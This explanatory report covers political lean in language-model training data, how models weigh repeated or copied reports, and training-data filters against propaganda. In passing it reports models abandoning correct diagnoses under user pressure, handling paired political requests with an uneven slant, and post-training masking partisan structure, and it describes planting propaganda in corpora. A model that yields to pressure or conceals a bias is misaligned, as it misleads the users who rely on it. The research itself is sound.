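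Training a model on political posts doesn't always strengthen its political bias. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which small models learned from political tweets and wrote new ones, which the researchers used to train the next generation of models. Over the generations, a growing share of the models' tweets was politically neutral, although nearly all were still about politics.

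### The political lean of training data

To find out which way real training data leans, Ceron and colleagues randomly sampled documents from six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and "neutral" included everything that wasn't about politics.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
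|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs | Post-training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

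The least filtered corpora, RefinedWeb and the Pile, have higher ratios than the two Olmo corpora. This is evidence against the idea that quality filters cause the lean, but it is weak because the corpora also differ in age and sources. Post-training data contains less political text than pretraining data, but that text is more one-sided.

The ratios depend on an imperfect classifier. In a test on news articles that people had labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger than the table shows. Other errors could exaggerate the imbalance. The classifier's instructions give "death tax" as an example of right-leaning language and "estate tax", the tax's official name, as an example of left-leaning language, so a dry legal guide might count as left-leaning. The classifier also labelled 14% of the neutral news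 articles as left or right. Most web pages are easier to recognise as neutral than news articles, but only about 6% of a corpus counts as political, so even a low rate of such errors can distort the ratios.

As a second check that didn't rely on the classifier, Ceron and colleagues counted pages from 94 popular American news outlets, using human ratings of their articles to determine each outlet's leaning. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%. The list itself had 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, because it covered the most visited sites.

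These figures suggest that professional news contributes to the lean but can't fully explain it. Even if every page from the left-leaning outlets counted as left-leaning, left-leaning text from other sources would still make up 2.75% of Dolma 3, compared with at most 2.17% for right-leaning text. Some of that other left-leaning text could come from social media, as well as blogs, charities, universities and many other kinds of site, but the study doesn't break it down by source.

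### Do models share the lean of their data?

Ceron and colleagues also compared the datasets with the models trained on them, on eight policy issues such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each dataset they calculated

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*),

where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. With 600 documents in favour and 400 against, to use invented numbers, the score would be 0.2. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides. They worded each one in 72 ways and collected 30 answers to each wording, which let them separate stable positions from random ones.

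The correlation between data and model averaged 0.88 and was statistically significant for every model except Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction before post-training, when its correlation with its own data was 0.91 to 0.92. That correlation was 0.96 after training on example answers.

The correlation is high, but it rests on only eight points per model. The pretraining datasets are also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model would therefore match another model's training data almost as well as its own, so the result can't show that a model's politics came from its own training data. People in general may also favour clean air and public childcare, in which case web pages and paid trainers could independently push a model the same way. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative and don't claim that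 changing the data would change the models by a corresponding amount.

Two other studies also link models' political views to their training data. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 political topics in C4, the collection of cleaned web pages mentioned earlier. It found a strong progressive lean on social and cultural topics such as abortion and gay rights, while economic topics were fairly balanced. It also reports that the corpus correlates with models' answers and that fine-tuning tests support a causal link. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' views on issues from US Supreme Court cases with training documents about the same issues. It found a strong correlation, according to Ceron and colleagues' summary.

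The difference between social and economic topics fits Feng and colleagues' suggestion that people argue online mainly about culture. But newspapers, campaign groups and universities write about gay rights too, so the difference isn't evidence of social media's influence in particular.

### What else could make a model lean?

Post-training could cause a political lean even if the corpus were balanced. The people who rate answers or write examples have political views. Developers also make deliberate choices, such as xAI's instruction that Grok shouldn't be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

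Several studies find that models change politically during post-training. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that the instruction-tuned ones generally leaned further left than the base models. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found something similar for attitudes to countries. They described conflicts, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked seven base models and their post-trained versions which side was more justified. They repeated each question with the countries swapped, so that a preference for the first answer wouldn't look like bias toward a country.

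Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. After post-training, models from six of the seven companies had moved towards their maker's side, with Chinese companies' models moving towards China and Western companies' models moving away from it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. It had no clear preference as a base model but favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1 after post-training. With only seven companies, six moves in the expected direction could be chance, and Qwen was the only model that ended up strongly pro-China.

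Bladon and Bent conclude that this bias comes from post-training rather than from the data, but their evidence doesn't establish this. As they acknowledge, a base model may have absorbed a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. Their result also concerns countries, and a model can favour its maker's country without leaning left or right. Ceron and colleagues asked about left-right issues and found that base models already had a weak lean in the same direction as the finished ones. Both results are possible if pretraining gives a model a tendency and post-training makes it answer consistently enough for the tendency to show.

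Post-training can also hide a political lean. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed the internal values of a base model and its post-trained version in partisan directions. The base model's text became partisan, while the post-trained model still wrote balanced answers. The paper takes this as evidence that the partisan structure remains inside the model and that post-training only disconnects it from the output. It also reports that the partisan score inside both models shifted by identical amounts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score depends only on the direction of the push and would have been the same whatever post-training had done.

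Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during post-training, are another possible source of political bias. Developers usually build them from pretrained language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that some of their values come from those models. Web text can therefore influence a chatbot's politics through both its own training data and the reward model, which makes it hard to tell how much of the bias comes from data and how much from post-training.

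### Multiple choice or open answers?

Estimates of how far models lean depend heavily on the test. Many studies make a model choose between fixed answers. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave seven open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a popular German voting guide, and allowed only "yes", "neutral" or "no". They placed each model on a left-right scale based on how closely it agreed with the parties in the German parliament. All seven leaned left. The smallest models were 9% of the way from the centre to the left end, and the largest were 22%.

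People rarely ask a chatbot to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation, and small changes in a question's wording can change the result. Faulborn and colleagues worded each of 89 statements in three ways and combined them with ten different introductions. Some statements came from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and the others came from the Political Compass Test. Results varied a lot with the wording, and the Political Compass Test exaggerated the political lean of some models, including GPT-3.5. The test has little documentation and includes statements with no clear political meaning, such as one about whether astrology explains things accurately.

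One of the wordings reversed each statement's meaning, which guards against models that agree with everything. The researchers subtract the share of statements a model rejects from the share it accepts, separately for left-wing statements (*L*) and right-wing ones (*R*). The slant is then

(*R* − *L*) / 2,

so negative numbers mean a lean to the left. A model that accepts every statement has *L* = *R* = 1 and a slant of 0. One that accepts 60% of left-wing statements and rejects 20%, but accepts 30% of right-wing ones and rejects 50%, has *L* = 0.4, *R* = −0.2 and a slant of −0.3. A questionnaire with mostly left-wing statements would place both models on the left.

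An average left-right score can also hide strong positions on individual topics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer questions from a national survey, which let them place the models on the same scales as real politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall, but only because left-wing positions on some topics cancelled out right-wing ones on others. The same model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another.

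Tests with open answers are closer to ordinary use, and their results differ on which models lean which way. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 news reports and compared the wording with left- and right-leaning coverage. Gemini was closer to the right than the other models, and GPT leaned slightly left. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured how positively models rated a sentence when it mentioned different politicians. Ratings were highest for left-libertarian politicians and lowest for right-authoritarian ones, but they were also fairly high for centrists. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 realistic writing requests, the results depended on both the language of the request and the developer's country.

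Elbouanani and colleagues tested whether a model treats people differently when they defend the same position. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user might oppose it because the state is overreaching. A questionnaire about the tax increase alone would not have revealed a preference for one set of reasons. Across four models, the acceptance rate was 13.6 percentage points higher for arguments from left-leaning users than for those from right-leaning users, after adjustment for the position they defended. By the end of the conversation, the models accepted 68.4% of arguments for progressive positions and 26.7% of arguments for conservative ones.

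### How current chatbots compare

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for slant that users would struggle to notice in a single answer. They gave models pairs of matching requests about subjects associated with the left and the right, such as gun control and the right to bear arms, or Obama and Reagan. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, harsh criticism of Christianity but declined to attack Islam in the same way, offering a shorter, more careful critique instead.

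The researchers scored each model on how similar the tone and framing were within each pair, and on how directly the model helped. Both scores are needed because a model that answered everything with vague caution would be consistent but useless. A model that enthusiastically argued whatever it was asked to would be helpful, but each answer would be one-sided.

| Model | Consistent tone and framing | Helpfulness |
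|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A low consistency score doesn't show which side a model favours, so the table can't rank the models from left to right. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, although the researchers found that other judges put the models in the same order. The two Grok models come from the same company but are at opposite ends of the table, so access to posts on X evidently doesn't determine how even-handed a model is.

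Developers publish much more flattering figures. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed signs of political bias. This is a share of all answers, including those about recipes and code, whereas Phan and colleagues asked only about contested subjects and chose requests that would expose differences. A chatbot that was clearly biased whenever politics came up could still have a tiny share of biased answers overall.

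A model's measurable political lean doesn't necessarily change users' minds. In an experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters discussed a policy issue with a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to argue for one side, it moved people's attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with ordinary conversations. Without such an instruction, they found no persuasive effect, and their data ruled out any effect above the threshold they had set in advance for a meaningful one. A gradual influence over years of use remains possible, but the experiment suggests that deliberate instructions are a more immediate danger than any lean a model picked up in training.

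### What would a neutral model look like?

Researchers can't say how far a model is from neutral without deciding what counts as neutral. For this reason, Aldahoul and colleagues avoid the word "bias" and compare models with people, but the result still depends on which people are chosen. On the scale that Exler and colleagues used, the German parliament is 37% to the right of centre, because voters gave more seats to parties on the right. That is further from the centre than any of the models are. A model at the centre of this scale would therefore be to the left of the voters.

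The problem is harder when a factual question divides the parties. Suppose one party says crime has risen, another says it has fallen, and reliable statistics show a fall. A model that reports the statistics agrees with the second party, so a test that counts agreement with parties would record a slant. If the facts supported the same party on several such questions, an accurate model would look partisan. Making the model agree with each party half the time would remove the apparent slant but make some of its answers false.

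*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models trained to prefer true statements to false ones also came to favour left-leaning political statements. The researchers had removed explicitly political content from the training data, and differences in writing style didn't seem to explain most of the effect. It may be that more left-leaning claims are accurate, at least among those tested, or that the models had already learned from the web to associate left-leaning views with reliable sources and training on truthfulness strengthened the association. The result doesn't show which explanation is right, and many of the statements people argue about, such as that taxes should be higher, are neither true nor false.

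Comparing paired requests avoids part of the problem, because a model can treat both sides with the same care without agreeing with them equally often. But someone still has to choose the pairs. Treating criticism of Islam and criticism of Christianity as equivalent is a political judgement, and people who think the two religions' situations differ would expect different answers. Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the political make-up of their training data, so that other people can trace a model's slant to its source. They don't recommend balancing the corpus, because giving every opinion equal space would mean including opinions such as support for Nazism.

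## What would a robust system do with bad sources, and how can that be tested?

A robust system's confidence in a claim would depend on how well independent, reliable sources support it, no matter how many pages repeat it or how firmly a user asserts it. This is easier to test than political neutrality, because testers can choose claims known to be true or false. They need both kinds, but the audits described earlier concentrated on false ones.

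### Two ways to fail

A system can err by accepting a planted falsehood, or by rejecting a true claim because it is new, unpopular or from a disreputable source. It could easily avoid the first error by rejecting every claim, or the second by accepting every claim. Robustness means keeping both error rates low when some of the sources are bad.

Imagine two systems that each judge 100 false claims and 900 true ones.

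| System | Falsehoods accepted | Truths rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 5% (5 claims) | 40% (360 claims) | 365 |
| Trusting | 20% (20 claims) | 5% (45 claims) | 65 |

The suspicious system would score better in an audit that used only the false claims, even though it makes more than five times as many errors overall. It would still be the better choice if repeating a falsehood did more than 21 times as much harm as rejecting a truth. It would also make fewer errors (85 against 185) on a topic where 900 of the 1,000 claims were false. The right amount of suspicion therefore depends on how many of the claims on a topic are false and how much harm each kind of error does.

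Ignoring all suspect text isn't a solution. A model can't tell a user that a story about secret laboratories is an old Russian claim unless it has information about the story and who spread it. Suspect sources also publish plenty of accurate information, some of which isn't available anywhere else.

Knowing how propaganda works can help a model, but it can also make the model too suspicious. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, catalogued the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims, such as borrowed authority and appeals to fear. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, playing various American adults, to rate how believable 240 false and 40 true claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Without help, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones. The gap grew to 2.06 points, as ratings rose for true claims and fell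 for false ones, when the researchers described the strategies and reminded the model that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false.

Gemini 2.5 Flash needed the reminder. When it had no factual basis for judging the claims, describing the strategies without the reminder lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 and didn't lower its rating of false ones. A test without true claims would have missed this. The size of the gains is less certain, because GPT-4o wrote all the false claims while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the models may have picked up on differences in style.

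### How much should one report count?

Bayes' rule gives the ideal answer. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a ratio that describes the source:

new odds = old odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false).

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. A source then reports it, and that source is three times as likely to report the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%. Five such reports, from sources that gathered their information separately, would multiply the original odds by 3⁵ = 243, raising them to 27 to 1, or 96%.

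Suppose 500 websites copy one report without checking it. They would have copied it whether or not it was true, so the ratio for each copy is 1 and the probability stays at 25%. Next-word training counts each copy instead. If a corpus contained the 500 copies and five independent denials, the formula from the first section would give the claim a probability of 99% (500 / 505).

The ratio also depends on what the source says. Suppose a ministry has a 90% chance of announcing that its new dam works if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The announcement raises a 10% probability that the dam works to only 11%. Now suppose the same ministry has a 30% chance of admitting that the dam has cracked if it has, and a 1% chance if it hasn't. The admission raises a 10% probability of a crack to 77%. A system that blocked the ministry would lose this admission, which is strong evidence because the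 ministry would rarely say something so embarrassing if it were false.

### When reports share a source

A system often cannot tell from the text whether one report copied another. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this with a simple case. Two sources are each right 70% of the time, and both say yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If one copied the other, the probability of yes is 70%. If they worked separately, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84%. The reports look the same in both cases, so any probability a system gives will be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

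Similar wording is a clue that reports share a source, but it can mislead. Bara had a small language model write reports on a fictional company's revenue, then used a common technique to group similar reports. Changing the wording of the reports altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while quadrupling the number of original documents behind them altered it by only 0.04.

Counting all related reports as one is also a mistake, because two journalists who read the same leaked document may notice different things. For numerical estimates, Bara shows that *m* related reports can be worth as much as

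*m* / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 1, any number of reports is worth one. If it is 0.5, ten reports are worth 1.8, and even a million are worth less than two.

The best current models can do this kind of calculation when they have the necessary figures. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) showed models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how closely those from the same source were related. In one condition, reports shared a source label but their errors were independent, so all six should have counted in full. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probabilities. When the researchers told them to count each source only once, they did exactly that, and their answers were typically off by about 20 percentage points. The same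 instruction slightly improved the answers of GPT-6 Luna, which had been less accurate without it.

On the web, nobody supplies these figures. A model has to work out for itself which sources copied which others, and the experiments have found most of the problems at this step.

### Do models mistake repetition for confirmation?

Copying is normal in the news, even without propaganda. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language articles had a near-copy from another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared owners and syndication. They then gave four models reports about invented people, so the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

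| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three reports in different words | Three copies, with a note that they have one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation despite the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 64% to 76% could be chance, but the model accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. A propagandist could get the same effect by having a chatbot rewrite each article.

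When Gemini 2.5 Pro saw the note, it accepted none of the false claims, but it also rejected all the true ones. By Bayes' rule, three copies from one source should be as convincing as one report, and the model had accepted 64% of the false claims after one report. Metales and colleagues conclude that the model took the note as a warning instead of using it to count sources.

Models differ in whether repetition makes them rate a claim as truer. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed four models a series of simulated social media feeds in which one post kept reappearing. Gemma 3 4B later rated the repeated claims as truer than new ones, as people tend to do, but GPT-5 nano did not.

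Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for certain sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. Most preferred facts from governments and newspapers to facts from individuals. But when a table of facts from a social media user appeared twice in the prompt, all the models preferred it to the government's version. They preferred the government's version again when the researchers printed the table once and named two social media users as its sources. Repeating the text evidently had more effect than adding a second source.

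Metales and colleagues also simulated a model that keeps learning from the news and tested several rules for deciding which claims it should learn. Each lie had one original report and ten copies. Half of the true claims came from a single source.

| Rule for accepting a claim | True claims accepted | Copied lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least three reports | 25% | 100% |
| At least two reports that don't seem to be copies | 50% | 57% |
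| phi4 approves after reading all the reports | 51% | 57% |
| phi4 approves after reading one report from each group of copies | 50% | 33% |

Requiring three reports of a claim led the system to accept every lie and reject most true claims. Requiring two separate sources, as many newsrooms do, worked little better, because the copy detector recognised each copy only 92% of the time. The chance that it missed at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and a single missed copy counted as a second source. When the copies were reworded, the detector missed them all, and the system accepted every lie under this rule too.

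### Trolls, means and medians

Statisticians study bad data with a contamination model, which assumes that most of the data is genuine and an adversary chooses the rest. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) uses it to compare ways of estimating an average. Suppose ninety users rate an answer 2 out of 5 and ten trolls rate it 5. The mean rises from 2 to 2.3, but the median, the middle rating when they are sorted, stays at 2. If users could enter any number, a single troll could move the mean by any amount.

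The median also fails when trolls outnumber users. With six trolls and five users, the middle rating is a troll's, and the median jumps to 5. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far. According to *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017), this is about one data point for the mean and half of the data for the median, and no reasonable estimator of this kind can do better than half.

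A language model behaves a little like both a mean and a median. Its probabilities work like a mean, since a falsehood that makes up 10% of the statements on a question ideally gets a probability of 10%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, that answer works like a median and stays correct until the falsehood makes up more than 50% of the statements.

The contamination rate on a topic matters much more than the overall rate. Six trolls have little effect on a forum with a million members, but they outnumber the other respondents on any question that only five other people answer. Waight and colleagues found that state-coordinated text was far more common on Chinese pages about political leaders than in the Chinese corpus as a whole. In a data void, where there is little reliable content, the rate can approach 100%. Reporting only that a corpus is 99% clean therefore gives very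 little information about these topics.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that even when most of the data is bad, an algorithm can often produce a short list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the truth. It can then use a small set of verified data to choose among them, and the amount it needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. These proofs concern numerical data rather than news, but a chatbot can do something similar by giving both accounts of a disputed event and saying who supports each, until someone finds reliable evidence.

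### Designing a test

A good test would pair each false story with an equally obscure true one. For example, it could pair Russia's invented capture of Volnoye with its real capture of another village, and ask about the second while only Russian sources had reported it. A chatbot that dismisses everything from Russian sources would get the first right and the second wrong. Without such pairs, the true claims would probably be famous and the false ones obscure, and a chatbot could score well just by believing whatever has been widely reported.

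Testers should write neutral and leading versions of the questions. Some leading versions should push a chatbot to accept a claim ("Why did Russia capture this village?") and others to reject one ("Why is Russia lying about this village?"). Testers should use several languages, including some with a state-controlled press and some with little text online. They should also put the same questions to a search engine, as NPR did.

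Pressure from the user should be tested separately. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) challenged models that had just made a correct medical diagnosis. GPT-4o gave up 16% of its correct diagnoses when the user repeatedly asked it to check, and 96% when a supposed chief of medicine insisted on a different diagnosis. A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on this test, so they separately checked whether models accept valid corrections.

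Some reversals that look like yielding to pressure have other causes. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) included a control in which the user said only that they had been looking at the question again. One partly trained version of Olmo 3 then reversed its verdict 46% of the time. They also found that models built from the same base model yielded on different questions, even when their average scores were similar. Testers therefore can't assume that one model's weak spots are shared by a related model.

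The test should also resemble real use, because a chatbot may recognise a claim as false when asked directly and still repeat it when it appears in a search result. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a set of logic puzzles. Models first correctly judged that a proposed answer was wrong, but adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when it was presented as outside evidence while they were solving the puzzle.

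To score the answers, testers need at least three categories (accepted, rejected and left open), because a chatbot that calls everything uncertain makes no errors but doesn't help users. They also need to check what readers take away, since a correction that scores as a success may still fail to convince them. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), answers to questions that contained errors averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three pointed out the problem. English and German speakers reliably changed their minds only when the answer refuted the error explicitly, while Chinese speakers did so only when it combined agreement with indirect criticism.

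### How many questions are enough?

Many audits are too small to rank chatbots. If a chatbot answers a share *s* of *n* questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*) / *n*).

If a chatbot scores 75% on 30 questions, the margin of error is 15 percentage points either way, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. With 100 questions the margin is still 8 points, and it takes about 300 to get it down to 5. Measuring both error rates that precisely takes roughly 300 false claims and 300 true ones.

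Asking a chatbot the same question many times shows how consistent it is, but can't replace asking new questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, three chatbots changed their answer to the same question in 3–4% of comparisons, and Gemini did so in 17%. Answers to the same question are correlated, like reports that share a source, so the same formula applies. If the correlation is 0.8, ten answers to each of 30 questions give about as much information as one answer to each of 37 separate questions.

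Comparing two conditions on the same claims takes fewer questions. Metales and colleagues used only 80 false claims about invented people, so each percentage in their table has a margin of error of up to 11 points. But when they replaced one report with three copies of it, Llama 3.2 switched from rejecting to accepting 52 of the claims and never switched the other way, which would almost never happen by chance.

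Testers should also replace the questions regularly. Companies can correct individual answers once they see the questions, and future models may train on the published results.

### Who decides which sources are reliable?

All of this gives power to whoever decides which test claims are true, how far to trust each source and which data counts as verified. Schuster and colleagues accept that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They point out that special interests can capture institutions, and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. The ranking they found in most models, with governments at the top, would benefit a government that controls its country's press.

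A developer who refuses to judge sources is still deciding how much influence each one gets. Training that treats all pages equally gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most pages, and propagandists can publish millions.

A system can reduce the power of the judges by checking whether reports are independent instead of whether outlets are respectable. Metales and colleagues take this approach, which lets an unknown blog count as much as a famous newspaper if it did its own reporting. But publishers can hide where a story came from, and two outlets that secretly agree on a lie look independent if they don't copy each other. In the simulation, phi4 accepted 60% of such lies, and removing copies made no difference because there were none.

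Developers could also judge sources by their record on claims that later evidence settled, such as election results or the capture of a town. Anyone can check such a record, and developers can keep a separate one for each subject. A new website has no record, though, and a propagandist could build a good one with accurate weather reports and football scores before publishing an important lie.

The work of Charikar and colleagues suggests that the judges may need to rule on only a few claims. If a small verified set is enough to choose between competing accounts, people with opposing politics could build it together from claims they all accept. They would probably leave out the most disputed claims, so the test would be weakest on the topics where propaganda is most common. A test of robustness also has to leave out questions of value, which have no correct answer.

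## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The best-tested defences act after a model has trained on bad text. Ordinary post-training removes much of a planted preference, and a small amount of extra training can make a model's political answers more even-handed. Filters that run before training remove a lot of junk, but they mostly score how a page is written, so fluent propaganda gets through. Nobody seems to have measured whether removing state propaganda from a corpus changes the finished model's answers.

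### Removing copies and poor writing

Deduplication counters mass publication. If it compares whole pages, though, it does little against planted comments, because the same comment under 250 different articles produces 250 different pages. When Graf and colleagues added whole-page deduplication to their simulation, it did not change how many comments survived.

Comparing smaller pieces of text could catch such comments. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a model that the Latvian company Tilde trained on 34 European languages. The system marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared in the data. The team couldn't run it on their English data, which was too large. An attacker could also get around it by having a chatbot reword each comment.

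Quality filters are the main defence against junk. To build one, developers often have a large language model grade a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then train a small classifier to predict the grades. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested three such classifiers on 100,000 web pages by having a model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. All three gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. With the usual cut-off of 3, an extra 5% to 7% of pages got through, depending on the classifier. A cut-off of 4 reduced this to about 1% for one of them, but a stricter cut-off also discards more good pages.

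Rewording a planted comment barely changes the page's score, which depends largely on the rest of the page, but a propagandist who owns the whole site can rewrite every page.

Part of the weakness comes from the language model's grades that the classifiers are trained on. When people graded 100 pages by the same rules, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had chosen pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pages.

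*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) explains that these filters can still improve a model because they discard the worst text, even though the pages they keep don't closely resemble the examples of good writing. This makes them useful against clickbait and spam, but less so against other bad content. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that such filters left most toxic text in place. Removing all of it might not be desirable, since Li and colleagues found that some toxic text in pretraining made toxicity easier to suppress later.

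### Whose writing gets filtered out

A quality filter that favours one style of writing also favours text by the people who write that way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites research in which quality filters favoured text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The filters' examples of good writing came from Wikipedia and a public imitation of the corpus that OpenAI built from Reddit links. Scores also vary by subject. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that science pages scored among the highest, so a fixed cut-off gives a model more science and less of the subjects that score poorly.

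Filters for offensive text can remove harmless writing about the people they are supposed to protect. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four common filters on sentences from Common Crawl. One of them removes any text containing a word from a list of sexual words. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, this one flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't give the overall chance that a sentence about a transgender person is removed.

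Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of the text that filters had flagged. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share of mistaken removals in a whole corpus could be lower. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that another AI system labelled as toxic or demeaning.

There is less evidence that filters favour the political left or right. Ceron and colleagues counted pages from left- and right-leaning news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% of these pages in the lightly filtered RefinedWeb and 79.9% in the more carefully selected Dolmino 3.

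### Blocking sites and topics before training

A domain blocklist deletes every page from the sites on it and costs almost nothing to run. The Pravda network's roughly 40,000 English-language pages share one domain, so a single rule could remove them. DFRLab recommends that developers audit Common Crawl for propaganda before training on it.

Blocklisting works only if the propaganda stays on known sites. In the Chinese corpus that Waight and colleagues studied, even a complete blocklist of known government and news sites would have left in 88% of the pages that matched state-coordinated text.

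TildeOpen's developers had a similar problem with Russian text. They blocked sites on public and custom blacklists, including the Pravda network and outlets under EU sanctions, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in what remained. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics, using a method that groups words that tend to occur together, and deleted every topic whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Russian still supplied 77.5 billion tokens, more than any other human language except English, German, French and Polish.

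Bergmanis and colleagues believe that nobody had filtered training data in this way before, and they defend the filtering on the grounds that Russian law suppresses dissenting views. Since March 2022, public opposition to the war in Ukraine has been punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and a later law restricts what people can publish about LGBT rights. Russian text on these subjects therefore reflects what is legal to write as well as what people think. The team argues that text in the model's other languages comes from countries where people can express a range of views.

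That argument is weaker for some languages than for others. Li, Haider and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied a much larger share of Serbian pages in Latin script than state outlets did of Russian pages. TildeOpen also supports Serbian, but its developers applied the topic filter only to Russian. The comparison suggests that Russian isn't the only language to worry about, though it doesn't show that Serbian has more propaganda, because counting pages by website misses state text on other sites.

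The filter also can't distinguish between opposing views on the same topic. An exiled journalist's report on the massacre in Bucha contains many of the same words as an official denial, so the filter is likely to remove both. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost cultural and social nuance, for instance from forums. A model trained without this text may also be worse at recognising Russian propaganda.

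Nobody knows whether the filter worked, because the team couldn't train a second version of TildeOpen on data that included the deleted text for comparison. Training the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. The team also hasn't tested the model for political bias, partly because no suitable tests exist for many of its languages, and warns that it may still produce Russian propaganda. TildeOpen did well on tests of grammar and reading comprehension, which suggests that the filter didn't badly damage its general language ability.

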